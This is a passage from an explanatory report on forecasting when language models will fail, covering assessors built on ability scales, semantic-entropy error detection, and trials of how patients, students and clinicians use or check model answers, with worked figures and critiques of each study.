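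An early test of an assessor used four versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to put data into a standard format. The test skipped any question with a forecast chance of success below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the right answers, so per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from 448 to about 242 and right answers from 552 to 544. Almost a third of the remaining answers were wrong, because such a low threshold removes only questions that the model is forecast to fail almost every time.

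In that test, the models' own confidence gave slightly better forecasts than the assessor. For the largest model, the Brier scores were 0.096 and 0.125 respectively (lower is better). Zhou and Pacchiardi write in their supplement that external assessors beat models' own estimates, and cite an experiment on more than 100 tasks that found this. The evidence on accuracy is therefore mixed. The assessor's clearer advantage is that it can reject a question before anyone pays for an answer.

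### Rating questions and models on the same scales

Many assessors learn from the wording of questions and do badly on unfamiliar material. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each question by what it demands. The method has four steps.

1. GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 rubrics. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it takes. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

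2. The model under test answers 16,108 rated questions, which come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Two language models grade the answers.

3. For each rubric, the researchers plot the model's success rate against the level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand is higher. The model's ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%.

4. A random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, learns how the 19 numbers relate to the model's success. It then gives a probability of success for any new question with the same kinds of ratings.

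The researchers did this for 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. They also compared GPT-4o's ratings of 900 examples with a consensus of human raters. Agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is generally considered good, although the human raters were five of the paper's authors.

The simplest illustration has only four scales. A model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and meets a task that demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model is predicted to fail because its second ability is 2 and the task demands 4, even though its other three abilities exceed the demands. Comparing averages would suggest the opposite, since the model's abilities average 2.25 and the demands only 1.25. Comparing each scale separately also shows what could help, which is a model with a stronger second ability or a task that demands less of it. Failure is likely but not certain, because an ability of 2 means a 50% chance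 of success at level 2 and a smaller chance at higher levels.

A model's ability score, unlike its accuracy, does not depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability score of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test repeated its hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3.

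### How good the forecasts are

Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two others. One was a language model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained to predict success from the text of the question. The other used an average of numerical codes for the question's words. The table shows discrimination, which is the chance that an assessor gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to one the model gets wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores are averaged over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones.

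| Assessor | Familiar tasks, new questions | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average of word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the assessor that used the ratings predicted success no better than the trained language model, but it took four seconds to train on an ordinary processor, while the language model took 300 hours on a specialized one. The ratings were most useful on unfamiliar benchmarks. The assessor's forecasts were also well calibrated there, differing from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for the language model.

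The figure for unfamiliar benchmarks is the relevant one for a benefits office, because the office's queries are unlike exam questions. Suppose a model would get 200 of 1,000 queries wrong, and the office sends caseworkers the 200 it is forecast to be least likely to get right. Choosing 200 at random would catch 40 errors. If the forecasts for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the office would catch about 90 errors with a score of 0.75 and about 113 with a score of 0.84. With the lower score, about 110 errors would remain among the 800 answers the office accepted.

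Microsoft's article *ADeLe* claims about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. The closest figure in the 2025 paper is a different measure, a discrimination score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which fell to 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Accuracy is also a poor way to judge these forecasts. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have been right 84% of the time without predicting any of the errors.

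### A benefits query from forecast to decision

A caseworker asks whether a claimant still qualifies for housing support now that she works fewer hours and her adult son has moved in. The numbers below are invented.

GPT-4o rates the query at 4 for applied knowledge, which includes law, and at 3 or less for everything else. The office's model has an ability of 3.4 in applied knowledge and above 4 in the rest, so the law is its weak point. The assessor predicts a 68% chance of a right answer. This is below the 95% threshold from the earlier example of a claimant who could lose her home, so the model should not answer alone.

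The office could send the query to a caseworker or to another model whose assessor gives a forecast above 95%. It could also attach the housing rule and have the query rated again. The model would then need to know less law, and the forecast might rise to 96%. However, the ratings measure how much knowledge the query demands, not whether the attached rule is current, so attaching last year's rule could produce the same forecast.

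In the study, GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning for each of the 18 rubrics, so rating a single query could require 18 additional model responses before anyone got an answer. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the ratings are enough for comparable forecasts, which would reduce the computation needed for live use. It would be simpler to test past queries and decide in advance which kinds the model may handle.

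*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls this approved range a "validity envelope". It is the largest set of cases in which predicted success meets a chosen minimum and the forecasts' loss does not exceed a chosen maximum. An office might require at least 95% predicted success and a Brier score of no more than 0.05. Both conditions apply to averages, so the office would still have to check groups of claimants separately.

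It should also define the range narrowly. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested forecasts such as individual risk scores and found that performance varied greatly between tasks using the same dataset. Good results on income questions would therefore be weak grounds for trusting a model with questions about household members, even for the same benefit. The paper also found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were a comparatively unreliable guide to their performance.

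### Disagreement between repeated answers

Another way to find likely errors is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Comparing their wording works poorly, because "she qualifies" and "the claimant is eligible" mean the same thing. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published a method in Nature, called semantic entropy, that measures disagreement in meaning.

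*HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version. A language program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p × ln p,

summed over the groups. Suppose the office asks about the claimant ten times. Five answers say that she qualifies, three that she does not, and two that it depends on her son's income. The result is

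−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03.

H would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The office could send queries with a high H to a caseworker.

This method can reveal uncertainty about a specific fact, which an assessor given only the question's general demands would miss. It requires no training on marked answers, although the office would need some marked answers to choose a cut-off. But the model must run ten times before the method can give any warning. The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026) also needs the probability the model assigned to each answer, which a commercial supplier may not provide.

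A more serious weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters answered each question ten times, it repeated the same wrong answer all ten times in about 12% of its hallucinations. *HalluScan* treats low semantic entropy as a sign that an answer is factually grounded, which is unsafe because identical answers have low semantic entropy even when they are wrong. A model that learned an old income limit could also repeat it consistently, and a caseworker who saw ten matching answers might trust it more.

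That paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, so that its errors are easier to see. Other successors do not retrain the model. Some measure how similar two answers are, instead of only whether they belong in the same group, and *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) proposes a statistical test that combines several detectors. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a 2025 method called SeSE also works with closed commercial models. Better ways of comparing answers will not expose an error that appears in every sample.

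A model can also forecast its own success before answering, but *RPRA* (2026) found that the quality of these forecasts varied widely between datasets. Reasoning models often made better forecasts, while smaller models typically did no better than random guessing. *PIE* (2025) points out that forecasting success is harder before the answer exists than afterwards. An office could therefore use an assessor to screen out unsuitable queries and sample repeated answers only for the rest.

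### Where the forecasts can fail

The questions behind the general scales are much more clear-cut than real cases. Zhou and colleagues chose tasks with objective answers that a program could grade, and avoided those that needed long replies or had several valid answers. They began with 21,996 questions and removed more than a quarter, including many that seemed ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, whereas caseworkers have to deal with ambiguous queries. Some medical tasks also contain few questions, with only 20 in the one on drug dosage. Zhou and Pacchiardi acknowledge in their supplement that real problems may differ in difficulty from benchmark questions in the same field.

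An assessor also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. The ratings of the questions remain valid, but the new version has to answer the questions again before anyone can retrain the assessor. Using a shorter set of 6,179 questions cuts this work to about a third. A hospital that had added its own cases would also need to have the new answers marked, and until then it would be relying on forecasts for the old model.

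More capable models may be harder to forecast. For o1, the discrimination score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, but it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. They plan to extend the scales upwards, which should help with difficult work but may help less with a reasoning model's occasional mistakes on easy questions.

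Good average calibration does not rule out confident mistakes either, because the assessor gives the same forecast to any two questions with the same 19 numbers. The clinic's first model failed only on children's doses. A question about a child's dose could get the same numbers as one about an adult's, and because the model was right on 90% of questions overall, the forecast for both might be high. A pharmacist who knew about the pattern would predict these errors better than the assessor. The clinic could fix this by adding the patient's age to the assessor's inputs, but only if someone already suspected that age mattered.

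The GPT-3 experiment, the competition between agents and the general-scales study all took place outside hospitals, schools and public offices. Zhou and colleagues describe routing, approved ranges and rejection rules as possible uses but did not test them in such settings. A benefits office could first test an assessor without risk to claimants by running it on past queries, having caseworkers mark the model's answers, and counting the errors among the queries the assessor would have approved.

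## Experiments with patients, students and other lay users

An assessor can warn an office which queries to keep away from a model, but a person asking a chatbot about a headache at home has no assessor or pharmacist and must judge the answer alone. Participants in the 2024 Nature study often accepted wrong answers as correct, but they were only marking a model's answers to set tasks. Other researchers have tested what happens when people use a model's answers to make a decision or to learn.

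### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on whether the best response to each was self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

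Participants read each scenario as if they were the patient. One group could ask GPT-4o, another Llama 3, and a third Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Participants then chose one of the five responses and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

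| | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right response, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone. In all three chatbot groups, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were significantly higher, at 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a success rate of a little under half. The chatbot and control groups did not differ significantly in choosing a response, and all of them tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

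The trial did not test why the control group did no worse. One likely reason is that most of the group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The scenarios also involved common conditions, which are easy to look up. The trial therefore compares chatbots with ordinary searching and does not show that a chatbot is worse than no help.

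Participants also had limited room to improve at choosing a response, since copying the chatbot's choice every time would have made them right in about 56% of cases, compared with the 43% they achieved overall. This limit can't explain their poor results on naming conditions, where the models alone were almost always right.

### Where the conversations failed

Averaged over the three models, chatbots given the whole scenario named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in about 69% of cases, and fewer than 35% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points in conversation and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer.

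Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see why suggestions never came up. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest anything else.

The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Another recommended the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK. In two conversations, the chatbot began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail.

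The larger loss came at the end, when participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one said it had "seemed pretty confident". A few noticed errors and steered the conversation away from them.

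The usual tests would not have revealed any of this. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their scores on a scenario also did not predict how real people would do on it.

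Participants were not ill, and they received £2.25 each. Real patients would have more reason to ask follow-up questions and could describe symptoms that a written scenario leaves out, but they might also be frightened or in pain. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower.

### Whether newer models would help

OpenAI has replied that newer models have superseded the ones in the trial, which ran from August to October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

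Better medical knowledge would probably do little to help models name conditions, because the old models already managed that 95% of the time. It could help more with choosing a response. Participants also received 34 correct suggestions per 100 that they did not use, and better knowledge would not change that unless newer models also explained themselves more clearly.

Two studies have tested newer models, but neither had people using the chatbots, so they can't show whether the Oxford result would change. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on messages written in the style of patients. The format of the test affected how often the models appeared to fail. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5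 gave the highest share of acceptable answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. But all three models tested sometimes understated the urgency or missed warning signs, and they made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases.

### Asking for missing information

If patients leave out symptoms, a chatbot could ask about them, as a doctor would. Bean and colleagues recommend this but did not test a chatbot designed to do it.

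Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how an assistant's questions affect the person who answers them. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or a flat, each with three fixed requirements. For half the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Every participant saw one correct answer and two that each broke a requirement. One of the wrong answers recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the buyer needed it installed within one.

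| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an answer with an error unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The assistant's questions made people more willing to accept its answers, and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. People also felt that the assistant understood them better. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%) than in a part it had not (43%). This is worrying for medicine, because a patient who has just answered a chatbot's questions about a headache may be least critical of its conclusions about the headache.

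The questions could still be useful, because they are meant to prevent errors and the experiment held the number of errors fixed. By these figures, fewer wrong answers would go unnoticed if the questions prevented more than a quarter of the errors (39 divided by 52 is 0.75). In the Oxford trial, the chatbots failed to mention a relevant condition in about 31% of conversations, but in only 5% of cases when given the whole scenario, so good questions might prevent far more than a quarter of these failures. This estimate combines two very different studies, and people choosing a lock may behave differently from people worried about their health, so a clinic would need to test it.

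A chatbot could also end by listing the symptoms it relied on and those it had not asked about, which would give the patient something specific to check. Neither experiment tried this.

### A tutor that withholds the answer

Giving students a correct answer can leave them worse off if they were meant to learn how to find it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied this in a field experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* and published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes.

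Over four 90-minute sessions, some students practised with a plain chatbot running GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Others used a tutor version that gave hints but not the answer, and a control group practised without AI. All the students then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the control group.

| | Practice problems solved correctly | Later test, without AI |
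|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Tutor version | 127% more | About the same |

If a student working alone solved 30 out of 100 practice problems, these increases would mean about 44 with the plain chatbot and 68 with the tutor. A school that looked only at the practice results would conclude that both tools worked very well, but the plain chatbot lowered test scores and the tutor made no difference to them.

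An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice, and reports that the tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm. This supports designing educational chatbots to give hints before answers, but the case is weaker than the practice scores suggest, because students who had no AI learned just as much. The experiment covered one subject at one school with a model from 2023, and a better tutor might help students more.

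Students with AI were also too optimistic about their learning, even the high achievers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where two of the researchers work. They could not be relied on to notice that a tool was harming them. As PsyPost points out, people need expertise to judge a model's output, so a student who learns less will later be worse at catching its mistakes.

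A tutor that withholds an answer to help a student learn is neither abstaining nor refusing, as defined earlier, because it may well be able to answer correctly and the answer would be harmless. The scoring reforms that Kalai and colleagues propose would not reward this either, because a correct answer always scores more than a hint on their tests.

### What people believe about an answer

To supervise a model, users need to know when to doubt it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right from its written explanation alone. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered general-knowledge questions.

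The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities inside the models. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, while people who read ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' probabilities contained information about likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

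On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have looked overconfident on such a set. But the choice of questions does not explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the answers.

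Laypeople can find it hard to judge the quality of medical answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions and found clear differences between the models. Ten laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, these findings are only suggestive.

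In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, the long ones typically had 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This supports using shorter answers to avoid undeserved trust, but not to help people find errors, which they did poorly at every length. A short medical answer could also leave out an important warning, which these experiments did not test.

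### Wording doubt so that people act on it

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, which left people at risk of trusting wrong answers. The Steyvers experiments show that people adjust their confidence when a model does express uncertainty. They had the most confidence in answers that began "I am sure", less in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and much less still in those that began "I am not sure".

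The researchers then simulated wording that matched the model's internal probability by keeping only the existing responses where the two agreed. With these responses, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. They could recognize a doubtful answer but did not know enough to choose a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model's answer would have been right in 39%.

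People who can look things up may do better. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, recommends phrases that express uncertainty in the system's answers, and credits Kim and colleagues (2024). In their experiment, 404 people in the US answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most also saw an AI search engine's answers, which were wrong on half of the questions. Some participants saw a phrase expressing doubt before some of the AI's answers.

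| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| "It's unclear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | – | 74.2% | – |

The first-person wording lowered trust and raised accuracy, both by statistically significant amounts, while the impersonal wording had no significant effect on either. When the AI said "I'm not sure", 34% of people reported searching the internet, compared with 23% when the same system expressed no doubt. These searches probably explain why accuracy rose here but not in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants had to rely on their own knowledge. An expression of doubt is more useful if it directs people to another source of help, such as a nurse's phone number or the relevant official page.

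Even so, people with no AI did at least as well as those who saw the hedged answers. That result depends on the AI being wrong half the time, and a more accurate one would have helped more. People who saw the hedged answers were also less willing to use the system, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid the wording that worked best.

Other ways of showing doubt have had mixed results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reviews experiments that highlighted doubtful passages or put the doubt into words, and concludes that only some types of cue helped people rely on a model appropriately. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), links to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but they can also increase trust when the sources provide little support.

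Wording that expresses confidence will mislead users if the underlying estimate is wrong. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current commercial models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A chatbot that turned its stated confidence directly into words would therefore sound too sure on hard questions, where a warning matters most. A developer could first correct the estimate using answers marked right or wrong, as in the abstention experiments.

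### Warnings tied to the case

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Because the notice is the same for every answer, patients can't use it to judge which answers to doubt.

The medical-question experiment gives an idea of how much indiscriminate warnings might lower people's accuracy when the AI is right. When the AI was wrong, people in the first-person group answered correctly 52.0% of the time if it expressed doubt and 43.6% if it did not. When the AI was right, the figures were 89.2% and 92.2%. Expressing doubt therefore raised accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right.

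Suppose a better model gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right, and expresses doubt about all of them. If the effects stayed the same, people would answer about four more questions correctly where the model was wrong and about 28 fewer where it was right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a warning is worth giving only when the answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. For a possible emergency, the threshold should be much lower, because a missed brain bleed is far worse than an unnecessary call. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, so they illustrate the trade-off but should not be used to set a real threshold.

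A warning tied to the case could also give the reason for doubt and the next step. For a sudden, severe headache, a chatbot might say that it cannot rule out a bleed and that the user should call an ambulance now. This would address the Oxford participants' difficulty in choosing among several suggestions, but Bean and colleagues did not test it. None of these experiments compared a warning about a particular answer with a standing disclaimer. Microsoft cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users. A health service could show half its users the standing disclaimer and half the specific warning, and count how many in each group choose the right level of care.

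## Trials with professionals who check the output

Doctors and teachers should be better than patients and pupils at catching a model's mistakes, because they know the subject. In a survey of 70 clinicians for a research paper, 91.8% had encountered a medical hallucination, and 84.7% thought such errors could harm patients.

Even with a random sample of 70, the true share of clinicians who had encountered an error could be between about 83% and 96%, and those who had seen errors may have been more willing to respond. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so those questions probably had a different number of answers. The survey also doesn't measure how common the errors are, since a clinician who has seen one counts the same as a clinician who sees them every day. Clinicians can't report the errors they missed, but researchers running a trial can count those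 because they know which answers are wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Lahore University of Management Sciences sponsored the trial, according to Decentrialz's listing, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

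Doctors who received sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. Doctors who received sound recommendations also had the right leading diagnosis more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three came with bad advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with flawed advice were right in about 62% of the affected cases, compared with about 90% for the control group. On that assumption, the doctors resisted the bad advice more often than not, but missed nearly a third of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

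The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have been better off without ChatGPT. The recommendations they saw were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and doctors who rarely see an error might be less watchful than these were. But a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test, which a written case does not allow.

A trial with pathologists had a more reassuring result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a specialized program, not a general-purpose model, and compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without its help. The program's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists were less accurate with the program's help in 32 observations, and 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong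 prediction. By that definition, the program misled pathologists in a tenth of the observations it got wrong. One likely reason for the low rate is that pathologists can examine the tissue sample and reach a diagnosis without the program.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, tested a behavioural nudge to make doctors more alert. The stated goal is for doctors' scrutiny to match the accuracy of the advice. This is better than making them suspicious of all advice, because they would then reject good advice too.

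### Whether a person improves on the model

A hospital can compare a doctor who uses a model with a doctor working alone, or with the model working alone. The two comparisons tend to give opposite results.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

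The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments and update the analysis. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. But people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

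The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. It is also biased slightly against the combination. When a person and an AI are about equally good, luck decides which of them scores higher in a given experiment, and the combination is then compared with the higher score. Vaccaro and colleagues add that results varied widely between experiments and that they checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

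In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians access to GPT-4. According to a review of such trials in *AI Consilium* (2026), this did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial by Goh's team, GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care, but the doctors took longer and did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI gave its opinion either before or after the doctors gave theirs. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but again the doctors were not clearly better than the AI alone.

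If a doctor using a model does worse than the model alone, the doctor must be rejecting some right answers or never obtaining them, as happened when participants in the Oxford trial left out symptoms. These experiments show that adding a reviewer can create errors as well as remove them. That doesn't mean the doctor should be removed, because the experiments measure average performance, and a hospital may accept a few more small errors to avoid one disaster.

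The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work. This finding is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. People also gained more from AI that explained its answers, but explanations may make people more likely to follow the AI, which is useful when it is usually right but dangerous when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not fully protect them. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

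### The model drafts and a tutor approves

The simplest arrangement is for the model to write everything and a professional to approve it. The LearnLM team at Google and the online mathematics platform Eedi tested this in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Over seven weeks in 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools used Eedi in their mathematics lessons. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor wrote the messages in some chats. In the others, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted each message, and the tutor edited it until it was good enough to send as the tutor's own.

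| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the same question on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Solved the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The supervised model did at least as well as the tutors. Its 5.5-point lead on the next unit is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. That lead was also measured with a single multiple-choice question, which is weak evidence of what students would remember in an exam.

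The 17 tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Most of their edits were unrelated to accuracy. The most common reason was pacing (44.3% of edits), because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone.

The team reports five factual errors, or 0.1% of all the drafts, but it looked for them only among the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. The count therefore leaves out any error in a draft that a tutor sent unchanged. This makes 0.1% a minimum, and the trial can't show what share of errors the tutors caught. Four of the five errors needed changes of nine characters or fewer, and a tired reader could easily overlook errors that small. In one, the tutor had to change a single digit in a sentence about the highest common factor of 6 and 9.

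LearnLM never taught unsupervised in the trial, so the results can't show how much the checking contributed. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The model received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The tutors were qualified teachers who could check a line of school algebra in seconds, whereas a doctor approving a discharge letter has much more to verify.

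### The clinician decides and the model raises an alarm

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, AI checks the clinicians' work rather than the reverse. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. As a clinical officer fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o. If the model finds nothing wrong, a green tick appears. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may ignore. A serious concern brings up a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still decides what to do.

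In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied the automatic version over 39,849 visits (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who rated a sample of the visits. The physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where the clinician had it.

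In absolute terms, these reductions imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. By the raters' standards, the tool prevented many errors, but far more remained. Those standards were somewhat subjective, since two physicians who rated the same visit showed only fair agreement on whether it contained an error.

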